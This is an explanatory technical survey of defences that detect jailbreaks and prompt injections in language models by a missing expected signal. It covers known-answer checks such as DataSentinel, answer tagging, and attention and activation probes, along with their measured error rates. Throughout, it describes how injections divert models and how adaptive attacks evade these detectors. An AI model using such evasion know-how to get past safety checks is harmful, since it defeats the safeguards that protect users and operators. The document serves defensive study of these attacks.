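# Using Absent Signals and Negative Evidence to Detect Adversarial Inputs to Language Models

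## What a missing signal can and cannot tell a detector

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Companies train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon. That training is imperfect, so many companies add a detector, a filter that scores each input and blocks it or sends it for a closer look if the score is too high. Most detectors check for signs of an attack, but a smaller group flags an input when a signal that harmless inputs normally produce is missing.

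Two kinds of attack matter here, and they are often combined. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates the hazardous request from the technique that disguises it. Testers send the request once plainly and once disguised, and check whether the model's safety behaviour is worse on the disguised version. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and meant to replace the user's task. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model in one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them.

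### Detectors that look for attacks

A presence-based detector raises an alarm when it finds features learned from known attacks or harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally for each piece of text. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. The weights are learned from conversations labeled for harmful and harmless content. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation.

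When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier that uses more compute reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in what Cunningham and colleagues call a shadow deployment. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure includes all flagged queries, so it is better read as an upper limit on false alarms. Hired attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

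Google DeepMind has put similar probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes may miss an attack that looks like nothing in their training set, a weakness that any detector trained on examples is likely to share. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and that their improvements to the probes did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

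An absence-based detector raises an alarm when a signal expected of harmless inputs is missing or weak. Its main advantage is that nobody has to collect attacks in advance. The designer instead needs a signal that harmless inputs produce reliably and attacks do not, and finding one that harmless inputs produce reliably turns out to be the harder part.

### The weight of silence

Call the probability that a harmless input produces the expected signal b, and the probability that an attack produces it a. The signal is then missing from a share 1 − b of harmless inputs and a share 1 − a of attacks. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the effect of a missing signal on the odds, that is, on the number of attacks per harmless input:

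odds of attack after silence = odds before × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

A missing signal carries no information if attacks and harmless inputs give the signal equally often. If attacks give it more often, its absence is some evidence that the input is harmless.

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, despite the popular slogan, as a short argument on the website Read the Sequences shows. The probability of an attack before anyone checks for a signal is a weighted average of the probability if the signal is present and the probability if it is absent, so it must lie between the two. If the signal's absence raises the probability of attack, its presence must therefore lower it. This gives attackers a reason to forge the signal, and they can try to do so by padding, which means adding harmless content to a malicious input so that it looks normal.

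How strongly a missing signal suggests an attack depends on how often attacks and harmless inputs each lack it. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, attacks give the signal 30% of the time (a = 0.30), and harmless inputs give it 99% of the time (b = 0.99). Out of 100,000 inputs, 70 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless inputs lack the signal. An input without the signal is therefore an attack with probability 70 / 1,069, or about 6.5%. The missing signal multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.70 / 0.01 = 70.

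If b drops to 0.90 and the attacks stay the same, 9,990 harmless inputs are silent and the factor falls to 7. The probability that a silent input is an attack is then about 0.7%.

| Harmless inputs giving the signal (b) | Attacks giving the signal (a) | Factor | Chance that a silent input is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 70 | 6.5% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 | 9.1% |
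| 0.999 | 0.30 | 700 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.1% |

The third and fourth rows compare two improvements to a signal with b = 0.99 and a = 0.30. Making the signal vanish from every attack raises the probability from 6.5% to 9.1%, while cutting the failures among harmless inputs from one in 100 to one in 1,000 raises it to 41%. The factor cannot exceed 1 / (1 − b), whatever attacks do. The strength of a missing signal as evidence therefore depends mainly on how reliably harmless inputs give it, at least until an attacker learns to produce it, as in the last two rows.

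In this example, the signal's presence is much weaker evidence than its absence. Its presence multiplies the odds of attack by a / b, about 0.30, which lowers the probability from 0.1% to 0.03%. This is somewhat reassuring, but 30 of the 100 attacks still gave the signal.

A harmless input can lack the signal for reasons unrelated to attacks, such as a reply cut short, an unusual language, a document full of code, or a user who types half a sentence. All of these raise 1 − b and make an alarm weaker evidence of an attack. 1 − b is also hard to measure. *PVDetector* (2026), which compares several detectors of prompt injection, uses 100 harmless queries to choose a threshold that wrongly flags at most 1% of them. But a detector that flags 3% of harmless queries overall would still flag no more than one in a sample of 100 about one time in five. In the worked example, a rate of 1% gives a factor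 of 70, while a rate of 3% gives a factor of 23.

Presence-based detectors also provide negative evidence whenever someone treats the lack of an alert as a sign of safety. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) concerns cases where a detector gives a real attack a low score and the system behind it treats that score as strong evidence that the input is safe. In the tests in *From Detection to Decision* (2026), two versions of Prompt Guard, a ready-made injection classifier, missed more than 90% of attacks at their default thresholds. When a classifier with that miss rate doesn't flag an input, the odds that the input is an attack are still at least 90% of what they were before the check.

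Some philosophers of science would resist the idea that a missing signal is informative only if the signal was highly expected. Brewer points out in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that researchers who study the ancient Earth often argue from missing evidence, although in their field finding evidence is typically not to be expected. Brewer proposes that such arguments are useful because they give researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. This seems compatible with the formula, which assigns weak evidence a small weight but doesn't determine what to do next. It also suggests a use for a mediocre signal. With b = 0.90, blocking every silent input would be absurd, since more than 99% of them are harmless. But it may be reasonable to send them to a better and slower check, which would then handle only a tenth of the traffic, including 70% of the attacks.

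### Thresholds, rankings and rare attacks

A detector usually produces a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the signal counts as missing. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks the detector flags at that threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. For an absence-based detector, these rates are 1 − a and 1 − b, so the factor in the formula is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate.

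In a hypothetical example, a detector gives three attacks alarm scores of 9, 6 and 4, and four harmless inputs scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1. If it flags scores of 6 or above, it catches two of the three attacks (a true-positive rate of 67%) and flags no harmless inputs. If it flags scores of 4 or above, it catches all three attacks but wrongly flags one of the four harmless inputs (a false-positive rate of 25%).

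AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless inputs, without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of an attack and a harmless input. The attack scores higher in all but one of them, where it scores 4 and the harmless input scores 5, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

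FPR@95 is the false-positive rate when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of attacks. With 20 attacks and 200 harmless inputs, one lowers the threshold until 19 attacks score above it, then counts the harmless inputs that also score above it. If there are 30, FPR@95 is 15%.

These measures can rank the same two detectors in opposite orders. Suppose detectors X and Y each have an AUROC of 0.90. X scores 80% of attacks above every harmless input and ranks the remaining 20% no better than chance. Y scores every attack above 90% of the harmless inputs, but the other 10% of harmless inputs score higher than all the attacks. Y has a much better FPR@95, at 10% against 75% for X. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, X catches about 80% of attacks and Y catches none.

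Which is better in practice depends on how common attacks are. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, about 7% of X's alarms would be real at a 1% false-positive rate. Y catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 10%, and then about 1% of its alarms are real. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) makes the general point that performance at a low false-positive rate is what matters for systems that screen everything an AI agent reads, because harmless material vastly outnumbers injected material. Existing detectors can perform very poorly on that measure. In *From Detection to Decision*, methods allowed a 1% false-positive rate caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks on a deliberately difficult mixture of test sets.

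Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculated how the rarity of attacks affects the share of alarms that are real. They studied agents, which are language models that use tools such as mail clients and payment services. The detectors they tested search the record of an agent's actions for signs of a successful injection. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold fixed in advance, it flagged 77% of the attacked sessions and 19% of the harmless ones, so it was only about four times as likely to flag an attacked session as a harmless one. If 2% of sessions contain an attack, 7.6% of its alarms are real. If 0.1% of sessions do, 0.4% of its alarms are real.

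The choice of harmless sessions mattered about as much. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alarms were real when Abbasi and colleagues counted only ordinary harmless sessions, and 3.9% were real when they counted only the benchmark's hard cases. They also reviewed eleven published evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, which nobody expects in real traffic.

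How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 trigger, a less capable model answers the query instead. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Because a substitute answer is a mild penalty, such a system can tolerate far more false alarms than a detector that locks accounts or wakes an analyst at night.

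### Three kinds of absence

The clearest case is a missing reply. In known-answer detection, the system gives the model a small task with a known answer alongside the untrusted text, and treats a wrong or absent answer as a sign that the text has overridden the model's instructions. The designer has some control over b, since the model will nearly always complete an easy task when nothing interferes. There is also reason to expect a to be low, because an injection succeeds by displacing the instructions that came before it, including the planted task.

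An internal signal is less directly under anyone's control. Researchers look inside the model for something that accompanies harmless inputs, such as attention to the user's instruction, and flag an input when that signal weakens. The signal is still specific, so they can propose a reason an attack should suppress it and test whether it does. But nobody designed the model to produce the signal, so researchers must measure how reliably it appears on harmless inputs, separately for each model and perhaps again for long documents or other languages.

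The loosest kind of absent signal is a lack of resemblance to known harmless inputs. The designer collects harmless inputs into a benign reference set, which defines what the detector treats as normal, and measures how far each new input lies from it. This is very close to anomaly detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that differ from a collection of normal ones and needs no examples of attacks. The boundary between the two is gradual. A detector that checks one internal feature relies on a specific assumption, that harmless inputs activate the feature and attacks do not. If it instead adds up deviations across a thousand features, it tests only whether the input is unusual, which is anomaly detection.

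Resemblance to the reference set is a problematic signal because attacks don't specifically remove it. A malicious request in plain prose on an everyday subject may lie close to the reference set, while a harmless one in a rare language or an unfamiliar file format lies far away. Here b also depends as much on the reference set as on the inputs, so it can fall without any change in the detector when users start doing something new.

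Abbasi and colleagues measured how much unfamiliarity alone can harm a detector, although theirs were trained on labelled attacks and so were not strictly anomaly detectors. They hid the tool names in the test sessions, making every tool unknown to the detectors, and changed nothing else. One detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. The unknown names fell in a region that training had not covered, where scores happened to lean towards "attack". When the researchers also hid some tool names during training, the second detector's false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

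Presence-based detectors and detectors that measure distance from a reference set tend to flag different harmless inputs. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a prompt injection detector that was nearly perfect on examples like those in its training data. It still blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts from public collections. These prompts were all on subjects close to security and shared vocabulary or structure with attacks. A distance-based detector risks flagging harmless inputs that share too little with its reference set, whatever their subject.

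## A missing expected reply: DataSentinel and known-answer detection

Known-answer detection gives a model an easy task along with the untrusted text and treats a missing answer as a sign of injection. This model is separate from the one that serves the user. It has no tools, and only a small program reads its answer, so an injection that takes it over does no damage.

### The key test

The defender first generates a random string, called the key. Next comes an instruction telling the checking model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and after it the document under test. The checking model writes a reply, and an ordinary program searches that reply for the key. If the key is there, the document goes on to the application. If it isn't, the program flags the document. As a formula:

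flag(x) = 1 if k does not appear in g(s + x), and 0 otherwise

Here x is the document, k is the key, s is the instruction to repeat k, and g(s + x) is the checking model's reply to s followed by x.

Suppose the key is RWQTBHM and the document is a hotel's email confirming a two-night booking. The email contains no instructions, so the checking model replies with RWQTBHM and the email passes. Now suppose someone has hidden an instruction in the same email to do a different job, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. The checking model does that job and replies "positive". The program flags the email because the key is missing, without having to detect the hidden instruction or identify the job it describes.

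The key is random so that an attacker who wrote the email beforehand could not have known it. Seven random letters allow about eight billion keys.

Here b is the share of harmless documents for which the checking model returns the key, and a is the share of attacks for which it does. Harmless documents that contain instructions, such as recipes, software manuals or emails asking for an answer by Friday, are the most likely to lower b, because they might distract the model too.

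### Training the checker to be diverted

An ordinary chat model can make a poor checker, because its developers have usually tried to train it to resist the diversion that the test relies on. If the checker ignores the hidden line and repeats the key, the document passes and goes to the application's model, which may be less resistant.

*DataSentinel* (2025) addresses this by fine-tuning the checking model so that injections divert it more easily, while the model still repeats the key when the document is clean. If fine-tuning cut the share of attacks in which the model still repeats the key from 30% to 2%, for example, the detector would catch 98% of attacks instead of 70%.

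The training takes the form of a game against a simulated attacker. In simplified notation, it looks for

min over θ of [ L_clean(θ) + max over z of L_attack(θ, z) ]

Here, θ stands for the checking model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and z for the text the attacker injects. L_clean is a penalty that grows when the model fails to repeat the key on clean documents. L_attack is a penalty that grows when the model repeats the key even though the document contains an injection. The attacker picks z to maximize L_attack, and the defender picks θ to minimize the total penalty, so the objective is called minimax.

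Nobody can solve this game exactly for a model with billions of weights, so DataSentinel alternates between the two players. With the checking model held fixed, a gradient-based search, which repeatedly makes small changes that raise the penalty, adapts the injections to evade it. Training then adjusts the model to catch those injections, which stay fixed, and the cycle repeats. The resulting detector raises an alarm when the expected reply is missing, but because it learned from examples of attacks, it loses part of the usual advantage of an absence-based detector. It is also trained only against the attacks that the search found.

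*DataSentinel* tests its detector on seven language tasks, including sentiment analysis, spam detection and summarisation, against both existing attacks and attacks adapted to the detector. False-positive rates were close to zero. The detector also missed few existing attacks, at most 2% according to the tables and up to 7% according to the text.

### Results on other people's tests

*AlignSentinel* (2026), a later paper that proposes a rival detector, found that DataSentinel had extremely high false-positive rates on direct prompt injection, where the suspect instructions arrive in the user's own input. DataSentinel did better on indirect injection, where the instructions are in outside material, but still failed in some domains, such as coding and entertainment.

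A likely reason is that the key test measures whether a text contains something a model will follow, and plenty of harmless text does. If a user writes "make it shorter" to a summarising tool, a checking model trained to be easily diverted may well follow that instruction. *AlignSentinel* attributes its better results partly to sorting inputs into three classes instead of two, which separates instructions that fit the application's task from those that conflict with it. DataSentinel has no separate class for instructions that fit the task, so the training that lowers a can also lower b, unless the clean training examples include plenty of harmless instructions.

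DataSentinel can also miss attacks that do not try to divert the model from its task. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) ran the released DataSentinel model on queries meant to extract an application's hidden system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. DataSentinel flagged 38.3% of them. Such a query may simply ask for the hidden text, without resembling an instruction that hijacks the model. DataSentinel was built for a different attack, so this is a limit of its scope, but an operator who expected it to detect malicious inputs in general would be misled.

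Near-zero error rates on a detector's own benchmark call for some caution. *Passing the Test You Trained On* did not test DataSentinel, but it shows how far such figures can fall for presence-based detectors. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on one benchmark and 2.1% on another, which consisted of outputs from an agent's tools. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full inputs from the first benchmark. DataSentinel also learned from examples, and *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) notes that its performance drops on unseen types of prompt.

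### Answers that must carry a tag

Known-answer detection sends its question to a separate model and discards the reply. Two related designs instead look for the expected signal in the answer meant for the user. They remove any part of the answer that lacks the signal and keep the rest.

The older of them, *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), generates five new tags for every query with a keyed hash function, a standard way of producing strings that nobody can predict without a secret. One tag marks the user's instruction in the prompt and another marks the outside text. In the output, the other three mark the model's reasoning, its response to the user, and its response to anything else. The model may answer every instruction it finds, provided it puts each answer under the right tag. A simple program then extracts the text under the tag for the user's response and drops everything else.

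This avoids a contest in which the defender tells the model to ignore added instructions and the attacker tells it to ignore the defender's prompt. On GPT-3.5, five standard kinds of attack succeeded at most 2% of the time, and attacks written with knowledge of the defence never succeeded. But on the smaller Llama 3 8B, those informed attacks succeeded in 26% to 34% of cases, depending on the injected task, compared with 60% to 98% without a defence. The tags were equally unpredictable for both models, so the difference presumably comes from how well each model sorted its answers.

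Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. Without the random tags, informed attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 6% to 18% of the time. Without the policy for how the model should sort and label its answers, they succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. The unpredictable tags helped, but most of the protection came from the model following the policy. The defense also lowered the quality of answers to clean inputs. On a ten-point scale, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, scores fell from 8.31 to 6.73 for Llama 3 and from 7.94 to 6.91 for GPT-3.5.

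In instruction referencing, the model cites the instruction it is carrying out. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness via Referencing*, got the idea from successful attacks in which the model wrote that it was turning to "the second instruction" before following the injected one. Their system splits the input into short numbered lines, with the user's instruction always on the first line. Before each answer, the model must give the instruction's line number and repeat the instruction. A filter keeps only answers that cite line one.

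On 900 reading questions with injected instructions, the defence kept the success rate of every standard attack on three small open models to 4% or less, compared with more than 90% for some attacks without a defence. For larger models, including GPT-4.1, the rates were below 3%. Accuracy on clean questions stayed level or rose slightly, but accuracy on sentiment analysis fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average.

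When Chen and colleagues removed two worked examples from the prompt, accuracy on harmless inputs dropped sharply for some models on some tasks. The models still answered correctly, but they no longer used the required format, so the filter discarded the correct answers. This is another example of a low b, since a missing reference meant only that the model had formatted its answer incorrectly.

Discarding part of an answer is still milder than blocking a document. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* points out that rejecting the whole input on every alarm lets attackers deny service, because one planted line can keep a useful web page from reaching the model. With tags or references, the user can still get an answer based on that page. However, the main model has to read the injection and be good at sorting its own answers, whereas a separate checker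 can fail harmlessly.

Fixed line numbers are vulnerable if an attacker learns about them. Chen and colleagues thought attackers were unlikely to have such detailed knowledge, but they also built a version that picks the reference tag at random for each query, and it remained effective against a range of attacks.

### Who controls the reply

Unpredictable keys and tags are hidden from the attacker but not from the model, which needs them to produce the expected reply and also reads the attacker's text. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) found that an adaptive attack could cut the detection rate of known-answer detection to as little as 1.5%. If the checker flags 1% of harmless documents by mistake, a missing key multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.5. At a false-positive rate of 2%, a missing key would be slight evidence that the document is harmless.

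DataSentinel did badly despite being trained against adaptive attacks because its minimax game covers only the attacks its inner search explores, and a real attacker can try others. More training might close one gap, but the tested text would still influence whether the key appears.

An expected reply is strong evidence only if a successful injection unavoidably destroys it and nothing else in the document can restore it. A reply that the document couldn't affect at all would be useless. A program that printed the key without reading the document, for example, would print it for attacks and harmless documents alike. Monotone detectors apply a similar one-way rule to their alarm score, which added content can raise but never lower.

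Software engineers have used this kind of signal since the 1990s. A stack canary is a value that a program places in memory between a buffer that might overflow and the data that controls what the program does next. An overflow running towards the control data overwrites the canary first, and the program stops when it finds the value changed. The attacker's data can change the canary but has no role in the comparison. The comparison in known-answer detection is also mechanical, but a language model that has read the attacker's text writes the value being checked.

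The closest thing to a repair in 2026 applies the canary to a related problem. Many applications help a model answer by fetching passages from a private document collection (retrieval-augmented generation), and some users try to extract the whole collection through repeated questions. In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) insert meaningless marker strings into the fetched passages and run the model twice in parallel. The first run answers the user and should output no markers. The second adds a request to reveal the markers and should output them. The system raises an alarm if any marker appears in the first run or if too many, usually more than one, are missing from the second.

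The second run is known-answer detection with the stakes arranged differently. A user who tries to keep the markers out of the first run, or to disguise them, will tend to spoil the second run as well, since the same query goes into both. Its contribution is small against naive attacks and very large against informed ones:

| Attack | Detected with the first run only | Detected with both runs |
|---|---|---|
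| Not adapted to the defence | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Adapted to suppress the markers | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Adapted to disguise the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

Between 0.08% and 0.15% of harmless queries triggered an alarm on three collections. The rate was 0.13% on the medical collection that Xie and colleagues used for the adaptive attacks, so an alarm there multiplies the odds that a query is an attack by about 700, even at the lower of the two adaptive detection rates. The extra run raises computation to about 1.9 times that of the undefended system but adds little delay because the two runs happen at the same time.

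The text under test still enters both runs, so the defense lacks the one-way influence of a stack canary. It relies instead on a weaker property, that an attacker must meet two conditions that are hard to satisfy together. The evidence for this comes from two kinds of adaptive attack on one application. The defense would also need changes to work against prompt injection. Someone copying a document collection needs the answer to include the protected text, which contains the markers, but an injection that makes an agent send an email doesn't need to reproduce anything.

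*AlignSentinel* trains a classifier on the model's attention maps instead of asking for a reply. These maps record how strongly the model draws on each piece of text while processing the others.

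## Attention withdrawn from the user's instruction: Attention Tracker

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens. At each position, a head gives every token up to that point a weight, which sets how much of that token's information the head moves to that position. These weights add up to 1, so more attention to one part of a prompt means less to the rest. The last token of the prompt matters most here, because the model starts its reply from that position.

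*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that in some attention heads, the last token attends strongly to the trusted instruction on harmless inputs and much less when the outside text contains an injection. The paper calls this the distraction effect. Its detector treats attention to the instruction as the expected signal and flags the input when that attention is weak.

### Choosing the heads and scoring an input

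Most heads show no clear drop, so the first step is to find the few that do. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, then made an attacked copy of each by appending a crude order to drop the instruction and say something else. For each head, they measured attention to the instruction on both sets and calculated

selection score = (μ_clean − k·σ_clean) − (μ_attack + k·σ_attack)

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of spread), and k is 4 by default. The detector keeps a head if this score is positive. Suppose a head gives the instruction an average of 0.60 of its attention on clean sentences, with a spread of 0.03, and 0.20 on attacked ones, with a spread of 0.04. Its score is 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12, so the detector keeps it. A head with means of 0.50 and 0.30 and spreads of 0.05 scores 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, so the detector drops it, even though its attention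 to the instruction also falls under attack.

On Llama 3 8B, the rule keeps only three of the 1,024 heads, or about 0.3%. With those three, the detector had an AUROC of 0.986 on one test set, compared with 0.821 when it used every head. Raising k to 5 left a single head and lowered the AUROC to 0.869.

The detector then averages the attention that the selected heads give to the instruction, which yields the focus score:

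FS = (1 / |H|) × Σ A_h(instruction), summed over the heads h in H

H is the set of selected heads, and A_h(instruction) is the total attention from the last token to the instruction in head h. The detector flags the input if the focus score, FS, is below a threshold. For example, with a harmless email and the instruction "Summarise this email", three heads might have attention values of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48, which average to a focus score of 0.55. If an injection in the email lowers the values to 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the score falls to 0.20. A threshold of 0.40 would flag only the email with the injection.

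*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) points out that the released code differs slightly from this formula. The code divides attention to the instruction by the combined attention to the instruction and the outside text, ignoring attention to formatting markers. A head that gives 0.30 to the instruction, 0.10 to the email and 0.60 to the markers therefore scores 0.75.

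On two public sets of mostly short prompts, Attention Tracker had AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00 across five models. It uses synthetic attacks to pick its attention heads, so nobody had to collect real ones. The score is ready before the model writes anything, so a system can block the input before the model responds. Hung and colleagues are a little optimistic in calling the overhead negligible on the grounds that the model computes attention anyway. Fast implementations of attention don't store the weights, and Kawasaki and Lee found that keeping them raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes on a prompt of 2,048 tokens.

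### Five internal signals on the same attacks

An injection may fail because the model ignores it. Hung and colleagues noticed that attack types with higher success rates drew more attention away from the instruction. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) directly compared five internal signals on attacks that worked and attacks that failed.

The experiment used two models with public weights, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each model received 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless controls in the same template, with a task followed by a labelled block of outside content. Another language model judged each reply twice, and a further pass settled the doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the reply materially carried out the injected instruction, so refusing, quoting or warning about the injection counted as failure. 800 attacks succeeded on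 Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

Attention Tracker's main competitor in the comparison is PIShield (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a presence-based detector. It is a linear probe on the last token's hidden state, the activations that one layer passes to the next. Zou and colleagues trained the probe on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, and chose the layer that best separated the two.

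The third signal is the exposure probe from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). This linear probe is trained on records of agents at work to detect whether the latest tool result contains an injection. A role probe measures how closely the model's activations for the untrusted text resemble those for a system message. The last signal comes from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, an Anthropic tool that translates activations into words the model may be about to use. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on how prominently words such as "injection" and "fraud" appeared in the lens's output.

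The table gives the AUROC of each signal against the same harmless controls. The 95% margins are at most 0.032 either way.

| Signal | Qwen, all attacks | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, all attacks | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
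| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Attention Tracker and PIShield have nearly the same overall scores on Qwen (0.794 and 0.793), but they do well on different attacks. Attention Tracker is much better at separating successful attacks from harmless inputs, while PIShield is much better at separating unsuccessful attacks from them. The same pattern holds on Gemma.

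The tie on Qwen is a coincidence that depends on the mix of attacks. The overall score is an average of the other two, weighted by how many attacks succeeded. Gupta and Tembey aimed for a 40% success rate, which is almost exactly the rate at which the two detectors tie on Qwen. PIShield would lead at a lower rate and Attention Tracker at a higher one. On Gemma, about 84% of attacks would have to succeed for Attention Tracker to match PIShield.

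### Why the two detectors disagree

To follow an injected instruction, a model has to use information from it when beginning the reply. The last token's attention to the outside text should therefore rise, and its attention to the user's instruction should make up a smaller share. PIShield's probe, by contrast, learned to separate clean text from injected text, a distinction that doesn't depend on what the model does next. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection gives a strong signal that it is present but is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one may give a weaker signal and influence the reply more.

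If they are right, PIShield would tend to miss the attacks that also succeed against the model, because its probe relies on the same internal recognition that helps the model defend itself.

But the comparison is probably somewhat unfair to PIShield. The original version takes only the outside text as input and relies on clean data containing no instructions. Gupta and Tembey gave it the whole prompt, which always contains the user's task, and trained it on 680 pairs instead of 20,000 examples. Probes can also pick up accidental differences between datasets. The 0.637 on Qwen may understate what PIShield can do, although the gap between failed and successful attacks is in the same direction on both models.

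Gupta and Tembey built part of the successful group by replacing some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, all made by one recipe. These make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so Attention Tracker might partly be reacting to the text they share. But they make up only 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen, where Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks is just as large, so the recipe can't be the main explanation there. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that differences in wording, length or source between the successful and unsuccessful attacks may also explain part of the advantage.

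Results from Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, are harder to reconcile with the idea that a model has stopped following the user's instruction when its attention moves away from it. Their attacks ordered a model to output a fixed phrase instead of doing its real task. Attention Tracker separated attacked from clean inputs with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models they tested. When Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of short texts, Attention Tracker also flagged every attack that the model resisted. The model resisted 322 of 500 attacks with the weakest of six prompt templates, and all 500 with each of the two strongest.

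In that test, lost attention was a sign that an attack was present, probably because the attacks were blunt orders at the end of the text, which may draw attention whether or not the model obeys them. Many of Gupta and Tembey's attacks sat inside plausible support tickets, logs and conversations, where an order that the model ignores may draw less attention. Some attention to untrusted text may even help protect the model. *Heads of Security* (2026), which trains gates on attention heads to make models resist injections, reports that after training most heads shift away from untrusted content, while a minority shift towards it and seem to help the model detect the injection.

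An attack can also succeed without distracting the model much. Zou and colleagues warn that detectors of this type may fail when the injected instruction is close to the user's task, such as an instruction to answer the user's question incorrectly. The model still needs the question to give a wrong answer to it.

Qin and colleagues show that attention contains information about both whether an injection is present and whether it succeeds, in largely different heads. They trained one linear probe to predict presence and another to predict success, both from the instruction's share of attention in every head. On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe typically used about ten heads and the success probe between 100 and 300. Among attacks, the presence probe's score predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.707 across models and tasks, compared with 0.953 for the success probe. Attention Tracker selects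 its heads by comparing clean and attacked sentences, without checking whether the model obeyed, so what its score measures depends on the model and the attacks.

### Which signal a defender needs

If an alarm blocks a document, it is usually better to detect successful injections than all attempted ones. A resisted injection does no direct harm, and blocking the document deprives the user of whatever else is in it. Qin and colleagues' full system blocks an input only if both probes raise an alarm. In the sentiment task on Qwen3-8B, it blocked between 0% and 12.4% of the resisted attacks, depending on the template, while Attention Tracker blocked all of them. At most 3.8% of attacks succeeded and were not blocked by the full system.

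On translation with the larger Qwen3-32B, up to 18.8% of attacks got past the detector and succeeded. That seems far too many for an agent that can make payments, and its operator might sensibly accept more blocked pages to let fewer attacks through.

Knowing that an injection is present matters more to an operator who wants to trace an attacker or protect other, possibly more vulnerable models that will read the same page. It is also enough when the response to an alarm is mild. Dong and colleagues, for example, insert a short anti-injection passage at the start of the model's reasoning when their exposure probe raises an alarm. On difficult settings of AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injections in the tool results an agent reads, this cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%.

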